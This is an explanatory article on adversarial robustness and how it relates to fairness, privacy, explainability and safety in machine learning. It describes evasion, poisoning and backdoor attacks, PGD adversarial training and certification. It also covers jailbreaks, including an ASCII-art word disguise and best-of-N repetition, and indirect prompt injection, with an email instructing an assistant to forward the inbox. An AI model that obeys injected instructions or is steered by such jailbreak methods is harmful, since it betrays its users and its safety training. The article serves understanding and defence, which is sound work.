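# Adversarial robustness and other trustworthy-AI properties

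## What are adversarial robustness and trustworthy AI?

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model's behaviour holds up when an adversary makes the worst possible change, within stated limits, to its inputs, training data or instructions. Trustworthy AI is an umbrella term for the qualities people want from an AI system before they rely on it, including fairness, safety, explainability, privacy and well-founded confidence. Developers can measure most of these qualities on data that nobody has tampered with. The two subjects are linked by the question of whether those measurements still mean much when somebody does tamper.

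Researchers were already defeating the simple classifiers in spam filters in 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks. Interest grew sharply after 2013, when two groups independently found an efficient way to attack neural networks. One group's paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), coined the term "adversarial example" for an image with a barely visible change that makes a network misclassify it. Principles for trustworthy AI came later. A European Union expert group issued its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in 2019, and other lists of requirements, some of them legal, have followed.

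### Standard error and robust error

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, written θ. The loss L(θ, x, y) is large when the classifier does badly on an input x whose true label is y, and training changes θ until the average loss over many labelled examples is low. Classifiers are usually evaluated by their standard error, Pr(f(x) ≠ y), which is the probability of a wrong label on a new example from the same source as the training data.

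That grade measures performance when nobody interferes. Accounting for an attacker requires a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' aims into disrupting a service, forcing wrong outputs, extracting private information and, for systems that generate text or images, getting around restrictions on misuse. Attackers' knowledge ranges from "white-box", where they know everything about the model, to "black-box", where they can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Keeping attackers ignorant of a model's details offers limited protection. Recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and Szegedy and colleagues found that many images altered to fool one network also fool another trained on different data.

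When the attacker alters inputs, the "can change" part of the threat model becomes a perturbation set S, which contains every change δ that the attacker may add to x. A common choice lets each pixel move by at most some small amount ε. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define robust error in this way:

Pr(some δ in S gives f(x + δ) ≠ y)

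Suppose a classifier mislabels 5 of 100 unmodified test images, and an attacker could make it mislabel 40 of the others by making allowed changes to them. Its standard error is 5% and its robust error is 45%. Robust error can never be lower than standard error, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

A network's accuracy can fall sharply under attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It labelled 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4% under a simple attack that could shift each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

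Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy on digits to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still about 50%. Accuracy on noisy data is therefore a poor measure of a model's adversarial robustness.

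Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes matter so much mainly because neural networks behave much like linear functions. A linear function computes a score by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the products. If an attacker moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With thousands of pixels, this increase can be large even when ε is tiny.

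Schmidt and colleagues showed that the problem is not limited to neural networks either. They studied two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class, where a single training example is enough to reach 1% error on unperturbed points. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed for low robust error grows roughly as the square root of the number of coordinates, whatever the learning method.

All of these results depend on S. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a limit on pixel changes is a threat model and not a full theory of what looks similar to a person. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change many pixels by large amounts, so a classifier with low robust error for small pixel changes may still fail on a slightly rotated picture.

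### The main kinds of attack

An evasion attack changes a deployed model's input to alter its output. It can be done without any mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues cite US federal prosecutors' account of a New Jersey man who wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face-recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters a model by changing its training data. In a 2017 demonstration called BadNets, researchers added a small patch to some training images and switched the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. Poisoning that leaves a hidden trigger like this is called a backdoor attack.

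Language models have brought two more. A jailbreak is an input from the user that makes the model do what its safety training should prevent. One example in Vassilev and colleagues replaces a forbidden word with a picture of the word made out of keyboard characters; the chatbot refuses the plain request and answers the disguised one. Prompt injection comes from somebody other than the user. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they were the user's own. An email might contain a line telling an AI assistant to forward the contents of the inbox to a stranger. This works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. (Vassilev and colleagues call it "indirect" prompt injection, since in their taxonomy the bare term also covers users who override an application's instructions.)

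An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence. Several early defences made it hard to compute the gradient, which an attacker uses to decide which direction to change each pixel. Attackers who knew this used an approximate gradient instead and defeated the defences. Another team designed an attack for each of 13 published defences and circumvented them all. Testing a defence only against off-the-shelf attacks therefore gives little evidence that it works.

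### Adversarial training, PGD and certification

Adversarial training is the best-known defence that has held up reasonably well. The developer trains the network on inputs perturbed to raise its error, with their correct labels attached, so that it learns to resist them. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

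The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. Training solves the outer minimum by searching for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For a limit of ε per pixel, it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the original image.
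2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull any pixel that has strayed further than ε from its original value back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

The name "projected gradient descent" (PGD) is slightly misleading, because the procedure increases the loss by descending on its negative. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, an older attack that needs less computation, takes one big step instead of many small ones. It is a poor attack to train against. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against large one-step perturbations, the networks learned to handle those but showed no robustness to PGD.

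Mądry and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, against an attacker who could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The adversarially trained network labelled 87.3% of untouched images correctly, against 95.2% for an ordinarily trained network of the same design. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. A score under attack is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might find failures that PGD missed. They thought much better gradient-based attacks were unlikely, because PGD runs from many random starting points all reached similar losses, but they acknowledged that this did not rule out isolated worse cases.

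A certified guarantee is a proof that, for a given input, no change in S alters the prediction. One way to get it is randomized smoothing, in which the defender runs the classifier on many copies of the input, each with fresh random noise, and takes the most common answer. The size of that answer's lead determines a radius within which no perturbation can change the answer. In practice the defender estimates the lead from samples, so the guarantee has a small probability of being wrong, which the defender chooses. Another way is formal verification, which checks the network's arithmetic with the tools that engineers use to prove software correct.

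According to Vassilev and colleagues, smoothing works even for classifiers of large photographs, but it usually certifies only some of the test inputs and reduces accuracy. They also report that formal verification scales badly to large networks. A certificate covers only its own perturbation set, and it shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is right. For example, a classifier that gives every applicant the same answer is perfectly stable, even though some of those answers may be wrong.

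### What "trustworthy" covers

Lists of what makes AI trustworthy differ in length and wording but overlap heavily. *Trustworthy AI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists six dimensions: safety and robustness, non-discrimination and fairness, explainability, privacy, accountability and auditability, and environmental well-being. Vassilev and colleagues are more cautious about grouping robustness with other properties. They hold that resistance to attack is neither a complete solution to any of the other characteristics nor a part of one. An attacker's influence is easiest to study for fairness, privacy, explainability, confidence and safety, and each of these properties must be defined precisely enough to measure.

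Group fairness compares a model's decisions across groups, such as men and women. For example, a hypothetical lender might use a model to decide on 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 40 | |
| Approved among those who would repay | 48 (80%) | 32 (80%) | 0 points |
| Applicants who would default | 40 | 60 | |
| Approved among those who would default | 8 (20%) | 6 (10%) | 10 points |
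| Approved overall | 56 (56%) | 38 (38%) | 18 points |

Demographic parity requires equal overall approval rates across groups. The model fails this test because the demographic parity difference is 18 percentage points. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who merit a favourable decision, here those who would repay, and the equal opportunity difference is zero. Equalized odds requires equal approval rates both among those who would repay and among those who would default. The model doesn't meet this requirement because approval rates among those who would default differ by 10 percentage points.

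So the same decisions are fair by one definition and unfair by two. Better predictions would not settle the matter: a lender with perfect foresight would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, which satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds and widens the demographic parity difference to 20 points. (Individual fairness, which asks that similar people receive similar decisions, is a separate standard.)

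For privacy the most exact definition is differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the distribution of a computation's results. Let M be a randomised computation, such as a training run, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

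Here ε and δ measure privacy loss, not changes to pixels. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, it can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. Developers usually obtain this guarantee by adding random noise during training. The guarantee limits membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

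Explainability is harder to define. Much of the research on it uses feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. For images, the result is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the highest scores. One of the simplest methods takes the gradient of the model's output with respect to each pixel, which is similar to the gradient that PGD uses to attack.

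A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. If only 60% are, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration is an average over many predictions, so a model can be well calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about a particular input. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that adversarial examples often cause such mistakes, with the model giving a wrong answer at high confidence.

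Finally, safety means that a system does not cause unacceptable harm to people when in use. What counts as a failure depends on the system. A driving system might fail by misreading a stop sign. A chatbot fails if it gives a user dangerous help it should have refused, and an AI agent, which can act through tools such as a web browser or an email account, fails if it takes a harmful action.

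## If a model can be manipulated, does it follow that it cannot be relied on?

A model that an attacker could fool may work well for years if no attacker turns up. Getting from "someone could manipulate this model" to "nobody should rely on it" therefore takes an argument. For any trust property, such as fairness, privacy or safety, it can run like this:

1. To rely on a model for a property is to expect the property to hold in the conditions where people will use the model.
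2. Those conditions include people with a motive to manipulate the model.
3. Ordinary tests use only inputs that nobody has manipulated.
4. An attacker can manipulate the model in a way that destroys the property.
5. Therefore, good results on ordinary tests do not justify relying on the model for that property.

The conclusion is about whether the evidence justifies relying on the model. The model may never fail in practice, and stronger evidence, such as a certified guarantee, could still justify relying on it.

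### What relying on a model involves

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something extra. *Trust* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Annette Baier's view that people can feel betrayed by someone they trusted, but only disappointed by something they merely relied on, such as an alarm clock that breaks. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Karen Jones's view that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, though Jones allows that some agents might be artificial. The argument above depends only on reliance, so it applies whether or not an AI system could betray anyone.

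Reliance doesn't require certainty either. Richard Holton describes it as planning around the supposition that something will happen, which a person can do while having doubts. Parents who lend a teenager the car may sensibly buy extra insurance, and a hospital can rely on a diagnostic model while a doctor checks the results. How much confidence is enough depends on how much harm a failure would do.

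Engineers use a similar idea. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's guidance on managing AI risk, adopts a definition of reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and "under given conditions". It also calls for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. Few people would dispute either point, but there is disagreement over whether those conditions include attackers.

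### Whether anyone will attack

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a model that can be manipulated can often still be relied on. The argument uses the "safety condition" from the theory of knowledge, which has nothing to do with harm. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong. The classic illustration is a driver who looks at one of the few real barns in an area full of papier-mâché barn fronts. The driver's belief that this is a barn is true, but it isn't knowledge, because a glance at the next field would have produced the same belief about a fake. In an ordinary area the driver would know, even though somebody could build fake barns there. Vandenburgh thinks adversarial examples work the same way, so whether they undermine reliance on a model depends on whether an attack is likely enough where the model is in use, not just on whether an attack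 can succeed.

The argument still holds wherever attackers are likely. Vandenburgh accepts that stronger robustness may be necessary where nobody can secure the inputs and the adversaries are sophisticated, as with bot detection on social media. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) lists spammers, malware authors and people who stream pay-per-view boxing past copyright filters, all of whom have attacked real systems. By contrast, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that attackers may have little financial motive to make self-driving cars misread road signs. Whether a system faces attackers therefore has to be established for each deployment, and the answer can change later. Once a lender starts approving loans automatically, for example, applicants have a reason to study the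 model that they didn't have while it was a prototype.

How common must attackers be before a defence is worth having? Suppose a defence loses a points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains g points on attacked ones. If all errors are equally bad, it pays off only when attackers account for more than this share of the inputs:

a / (a + g)

In a comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the break-even share of inputs from attackers was 7.1% for one defended image classifier, which implies a gain of about 13 points under attack for each point lost on ordinary inputs. This figure treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. If an error caused by an attacker did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share would fall below 0.1%. Both figures hold only if real attackers use the kind of attack in the test.

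Adversarial attacks also take effort, and an attacker may have easier options. Making a subtle adversarial stop sign takes expertise, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could just knock the sign over or put a bag on it. They make similar points about other scenarios from the research literature. For example, a driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can buy a spray that makes the number plate unreadable in photographs, even to a human reviewer. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on evaluations of deployed systems, likewise found that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

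This is a good reason to doubt that a defence against subtle pixel changes would make a car safer, but not a good reason to rely on the car. If knocking over a sign causes a crash, the attacker has an easier way to get the same result, and the ordinary tests missed that one too. The objection is stronger when every available attack takes more effort than it is worth to the attacker. But attacks can be very easy. Gilmer and colleagues took a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained to resist small pixel changes, and drew a line at a random angle across each image. This required no knowledge of the model, and the median number of tries before an error was six.

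### Safeguards outside the model

A defender can also leave the model as it is and protect it with measures outside the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews case studies taken mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It concludes that existing techniques outside machine learning can largely reduce either the likelihood of an attack or its chance of success. Robust models appeared most useful when an earlier break-in had exposed the data an attacker would need for a white-box attack, or when the developer had to ship the model to users, who could take it apart.

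I would be wrong to rely on a vault door because there is a guard, but I might well rely on the bank.

 

When a model has outside safeguards, people rely on the whole system rather than on the model alone, so the same argument applies to the system. Someone has to test the safeguards against people trying to get round them. Some safeguards also don't stop certain attackers. Restricting access, for example, keeps strangers out, but the person who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually a legitimate user.

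### Average-case and worst-case assurance

An ordinary test gives average-case assurance. The tester counts failures on a sample of inputs to estimate the failure rate on further inputs from the same source. Carlini and colleagues observe that a few hundred or a thousand examples often suffice for this. Worst-case assurance concerns the input an attacker would choose, and a sample average cannot estimate how the model will handle that input. They give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so the results will almost certainly look the same as for a system that never fails. The difference between the two systems hardly matters if inputs are random, but it is very important if somebody can find the failing input and submit it at will.

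Some test sets do contain manipulated inputs. The developer of a spam filter, for example, can test it on last month's spam, which spammers wrote to get past filters. Gilmer and colleagues explain that if an attacker's method doesn't depend on the defender's model, it produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. Once attackers adjust their inputs to the defender's model, there is no fixed distribution to sample. Good results on old attacks are therefore evidence only about attackers who don't adapt.

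A model's error rate under attack (robust error) is never lower than its error rate on unaltered inputs (standard error), so ordinary tests show the least that attackers can achieve. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. A defence that raises standard error makes this attack easier.

Worst-case assurance is hard to get because adversarial robustness is what Carlini and colleagues call a "negative goal", meaning the defender has to show that no attack works. One successful attack refutes the claim, and a failed attack supports it only as far as the attacker was skilled and well informed. The researchers therefore recommend testing on the assumption that attackers know how the defence works, apart from small secrets that the defender can easily replace, such as a cryptographic key.

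Worst-case tests can be useful even when nobody expects an attack. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the example of testing a self-driving car in adversarial situations without expecting a real attacker to try to crash it. If a powerful adversary cannot make the car fail, bad luck probably won't either. But an adversary's success doesn't show that the car is likely to fail by chance, because the attack may need a combination of changes that would almost never occur on its own.

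Large services can also have rare failures without being attacked, and ordinary tests may be too small to reveal them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model may give only safe responses in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimated the probability that each test query would produce a given bad behaviour, and found that the largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries. This let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the query volume they had tested.

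### An invented example: 200 tries at a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot refuses 99.5% of harmful requests. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any model that varies its answers. If each try has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of N tries succeeds is

1 − 0.995^N

The chance of at least one failure is about 10% over 20 tries, 63% over 200, and 99% over 1,000. The test result of 99.5% was accurate, but it applied to a single try.

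An attacker who learns between tries does better. If learning from 100 failures raises the chance of success to 2% on each of the next 100 tries, the total chance over all 200 tries rises from 63% to 92%. A safeguard outside the model can lower it again. If a provider suspends an account after ten refusals, its owner has about a 5% chance of success, although someone with 20 accounts still gets 200 tries.

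The formula also assumes that all requests are equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that one request in ten has a 5% chance per try and the rest have none. A single try at each request still gives an average success rate of 0.5%, but after 200 tries at each, almost all of the vulnerable tenth would have succeeded, for a total of about 10%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation by giving each request its own success probability. In their model, the share of requests that have not succeeded after N tries shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where α depends on the attack, the chatbot and the method of judging success. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many tries cuts that share by about 60%. Attacks differ in α, so a single-try test can rank them wrongly. Against one OpenAI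 model, an attack that did worse than another on the first try had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

An attacker who wants dangerous instructions needs to succeed only once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts this with the case of an attacker who needs consistent results, where an attack counts as successful only if every try works. By that measure, more tries make success less likely. In the invented example, the chance that two tries both succeed is 0.0025%.

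Repeating a request also works on real models. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small, older model, without a jailbreak. An automated judge found no successes when they sent each request once, but at least one success for half of the requests when they sent each 100 times. An informal check by hand lowered the figure to about 42% because some of the answers were incoherent.

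### An invented example: a lender's approval gap

The other worked example concerns fairness, again with invented numbers. A lender's model approves 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A (50%) and 480 of 1,000 in group B (48%). An attacker tampers with one of the model's data sources and pushes 100 of the approved applicants in group B just below the approval threshold. Group B's approval rate falls to 38% while group A's stays at 50%, so the demographic parity difference grows from 2 percentage points to 12.

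Only 100 of the 2,000 decisions have changed, so overall accuracy cannot have fallen by more than 5 points. Random errors in the same data source would probably have changed the gap much less, because they would have pushed some applicants above the threshold and others below it. The number of applicants close to the threshold limits how much the attacker can change the gap. The original gap has little effect on this limit, so even a lender that started with no gap could end up with one of 10 points.

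### Weakness in one respect but not another

The lender's problem is not evidence that its model leaks private data. People usually rely on someone or something for a particular purpose, and might trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after a child. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust in AI in a similar way. A person trusts a model to keep a specific "contract", and the model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it is capable of keeping it. An attack therefore shows that a model cannot be relied on only if it breaks the same contract that people are relying on. Showing that an attacker can change a classifier's labels doesn't by itself show that the attacker can recover its training data.

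NIST appears to take the opposite view when it writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". That is reasonable for an overall verdict on a system, since one serious weakness may be enough to rule it out, but it doesn't follow that each property is as weak as the weakest one. Still, the properties are not fully separate. For example, group fairness is a statistic of the model's decisions, so anyone who can change enough decisions can change it.

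### People can be manipulated too

Human judgement isn't adversarially robust either. Vandenburgh notes that people cannot always tell a convincing lie from the truth, and Gilmer and colleagues give camouflage and disguises as other ways people are fooled. If we couldn't rely on anyone who can be manipulated, we couldn't rely on doctors or bank clerks.

This defeats the crude version of the argument, in which any possible manipulation rules out reliance. It is a weaker reply to the version about evidence. Banks that expect fraud require second signatures and audits rather than relying on a clerk's general record of good judgement. Models' failures can also be easier to exploit than people's. Ian Goodfellow argues, in a passage of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues that presents only his view, that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. A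 trick that works on one copy of a model will usually work on every copy, whereas a con artist has to start again with each victim. A clerk who keeps getting the same improper request is also likely to report it, which a model may not do.

A narrower form of the argument holds despite these objections. Ordinary tests don't justify relying on a system for a property if someone has the motive and access to attack the system, the attack would affect that property, and it would be worthwhile for the attacker even with the safeguards around the model.

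### Four routes from adversarial weakness to other properties

Adversarial weakness can affect a trust property in four ways, all of which the lender can illustrate. The most direct is an attack on the property itself, as when somebody who wants group B to lose out chooses the 100 applicants for that purpose. Jailbreaks aimed at a chatbot's safety and membership inference aimed at privacy are also attacks of this kind. Testing for this weakness requires attacking the property, and a failed attempt proves little. Cresswell (2025) observes in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that an unsuccessful membership inference attack doesn't show that a model protects privacy, because a stronger attack might succeed.

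An attack on accuracy can also damage another property, such as fairness, as a side effect. Suppose a competitor only wants the lender to turn away good customers, so it manipulates the model into rejecting the creditworthy applicants whose decisions are easiest to change. If most of them belong to group B, the approval gap widens, even though the competitor wasn't trying to widen it. A lender that measured only overall accuracy under attack would miss this, because that figure averages over both groups.

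Sometimes a defence changes the property, even when no attacker is present. The lender might use adversarial training and find that the new model treats the groups differently from the old one. Cresswell reviews evidence that adversarial training can widen the differences in accuracy between classes, though a wider gap between classes such as "cat" and "truck" does not necessarily mean a wider gap between groups of people. Cresswell also cites a test in which all six defences made membership inference more successful. The lender could detect some of these changes by comparing the defended and undefended models on ordinary data, but only if it measures more than accuracy.

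The remaining route is to manipulate the evidence for the property and leave the property itself unchanged. An explanation might hide the model's use of applicants' gender, or someone might doctor the sample of decisions that the lender gives to an auditor. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* counts trust as warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that damaging the model's ability to keep its contract would change the person's trust. An auditor with a doctored sample would keep believing that the model was fair whatever happened to its decisions, so even if the belief were correct, it would be correct only by luck.

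*A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 380 papers, makes part of this division by separating research on how well fairness methods and explanations withstand manipulation from research on the trade-offs that robustness methods cause. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one problem can create another. If the lender adopts adversarial training to stop attackers from pushing applicants over the threshold, it has to check the approval gap again on unmanipulated applications.

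## How are robustness, fairness and privacy related mathematically?

Robustness, fairness and privacy each require something about a model to stay the same when something else changes. A few altered pixels shouldn't change a photograph's label, an applicant's gender shouldn't change a loan decision, and one patient's record should barely change the model that a hospital trains. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, call these "invariance" requirements. The requirements differ in what changes and when:

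| Property | What changes | When | What should stay stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The input, or the environment it comes from | In use | The model's predictions or performance |
| Fairness | A protected attribute, such as gender | In use | The predictions, or how often each one occurs |
| Privacy | One person's record | In training | The distribution of training results |

A model that gives everyone the same answer makes stable predictions under all of these changes. Robustness, fairness and privacy can therefore conflict only when the model also has to be useful.

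### Trade-offs as conflicting demands for stability

Binkyte and colleagues argue that trade-offs between trust properties are not limited to particular methods, because training for accuracy rewards a model for using any correlation that helps it predict, while each trust property requires that it not depend on certain things. For example, age may help predict whether a patient will return to hospital, partly because older patients are sicker. Excluding everything connected with age would discard medical information, but a model that uses all of it may discriminate.

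Their remedy is a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Developers decide which paths from age to the outcome are acceptable and block the others.

They illustrate this with a simulation of 6,000 patients, in which models predict readmission within 30 days. Age affects readmission through laboratory results, through insurance type, and, to a small extent, directly. The researchers count the path through laboratory results as legitimate and the other two as unfair. Hospitals differ in their policies, which affect readmission, and in a measurement artifact, which doesn't. To test robustness, the researchers train models without one hospital's patients and then evaluate them on those patients.

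A standard fairness method removed age from the inputs and penalised differences between the age groups' average predictions. This weakened the influence of laboratory results as well as insurance type, so accuracy fell and the model relied more on the artifact. Adding noise to every input also reduced accuracy, and an adversary could still infer patients' insurance type, partly from their laboratory results. The model built from the causal graph used only laboratory results and the hospital's identity, and it scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with partial causal knowledge, trained on extra simulated hospitals, was the most robust.

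The simulation is weak evidence that the remedy would work elsewhere. The researchers gave the causal model the true graph, which developers would normally have to work out, and a mistaken graph can make a model stable under the wrong changes. They also tested only one set of equations, and the scoring favoured the causal model. The explainability score, for example, was the share of variation in predictions that came from laboratory results and the hospital. The causal model used nothing else, so it was bound to get a perfect score. The fairness and privacy scores both depended on insurance type, so ignoring it improved both. The researchers acknowledge these limits.

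The robustness test also involves a new hospital but no attacker. Laboratory results may predict readmission equally well at every hospital and still be easy to falsify. The causal model relies on little else, so it would be a good target for anyone who could falsify them.

### Individual fairness as robustness under another distance

The link between fairness and robustness is exact for individual fairness, which asks that similar people receive similar decisions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, expressed this as a Lipschitz condition, which limits how quickly a function's output can change. In a common form, it requires for every pair of people x and x′ that

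|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Here f(x) is the model's score for person x, d(x, x′) measures how different x and x′ are for the purpose of the decision, and L is a constant. Suppose L = 1 and a lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5. If an applicant scores 0.7, the lender must also approve everyone less than 0.2 away from that applicant. This is a local robustness guarantee that applies to similar people instead of perturbed images.

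Robustness and fairness differ in the distance d they use. Robustness research usually measures how much an attacker changes the numbers in an input. If a lender codes gender as 0 or 1, switching it changes the input by 1, so a model can resist every change of up to 0.1 and still treat men and women differently. A fairness distance can ignore gender, so two applicants who differ only in gender are at distance zero and must get the same score.

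An experiment by Yurochkin, Bower and Sun in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019) shows how much the choice of distance matters. They trained a network to classify words as positive or negative, then compared its scores for typically white and typically African-American names. A fair model should give every name the same score. Their method resembles adversarial training, but it counts differences between names as zero distance, so the adversary can make those changes without limit.

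| Training | Accuracy | Racial gap in name scores | Gender gap in name scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 |
| Robust under ordinary distance | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 |
| Robust under fairness distance | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Ordinary robustness reduced the racial gap by less than half. The fairness distance in the last row came from a general list of baby names. Building it from the names in the test instead reduced the racial gap further, to 0.11. But it also raised the gap between "Let's go get Italian food" and the same sentence about Mexican food from 0.23 to 1.11, which shows that fairness training can overfit, as ordinary training can.

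Methods for certifying robustness also work for individual fairness. *Individual Fairness Revisited* (Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020) uses randomized smoothing to make models individually fair. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) trains one network to map similar people to nearby points. If a second network provably gives the same answer throughout the region containing the points for everyone similar to a given person, the whole system is individually fair to that person.

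Such a certificate covers one person and those similar to them. *Fairify* (2022), which presents a tool for verifying fairness, points out that individual fairness needs a guarantee over all possible inputs. This is much harder to obtain. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, report that the tool proved none of 25 commonly used classifiers fair, found violations in 19 and was inconclusive on the other six. Building the guarantee into training can also be slow. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) cites a method that took up to 12 hours on several graphics processors for a network with only 32 hidden units.

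Zhang and Sun instead start from a network that the verifier has already proved fair, and design the training updates to preserve fairness on average. In one of their tests, networks predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. Changing a student's recorded gender left an ordinary network's prediction unchanged for only 25.6% of students, compared with 51.1% for Ruoss and colleagues' method and 100% for Zhang and Sun's. All three networks were about 84.4% accurate. In predictions of reoffending, however, Zhang and Sun's method was less accurate than ordinary training, at 67.8% against 72.5%.

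Their definition of fairness changes only the protected attribute. A model that never receives the attribute passes automatically, even if it uses insurance type as a stand-in. A richer distance could rule this out, but someone has to choose it. Dwork and colleagues called justifying the distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) describes choosing whom to compare as a recurring difficulty. Choosing a threat model requires an accurate account of what attackers can do, but choosing a fairness distance also requires a moral judgement about which differences between people should count.

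### From differential privacy to certified robustness

Dwork and colleagues showed that differential privacy is a Lipschitz condition as well. Datasets take the place of people, and the distance between two datasets is ε times the number of records by which they differ. For every possible result o of a randomised computation M, the condition is

|ln Pr[M(D) = o] − ln Pr[M(D′) = o]| ≤ ε · (number of differing records)

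When the datasets differ in one record, this is the usual definition of differential privacy with δ = 0.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, turned this mathematics into a defence called PixelDP. They treat an image as the dataset and its pixels as the records. The network adds random noise while it processes the image, with enough noise to make its scores differentially private for any pixel change up to a chosen size. It then averages its scores over many runs. If A_k(x) is the random score for label k and E means the average, no change of that size can dislodge k from first place when

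E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) · max over i ≠ k of E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε)δ

The proof bounds each label's average score after an allowed change. The leading label's score is at least (E[A_k(x)] − δ)/e^ε, and a rival's is at most e^ε · E[A_i(x)] + δ. The condition ensures that the leader's lower bound is above every rival's upper bound.

For example, suppose ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, and "stop sign" has an average score of 0.70 and its nearest rival 0.20. An attacker could at most lower the first score to about 0.42 and raise the second to about 0.34, so the label would not change. With starting scores of 0.55 and 0.30, the two ranges would overlap and the label could not be certified, though an attack might still fail.

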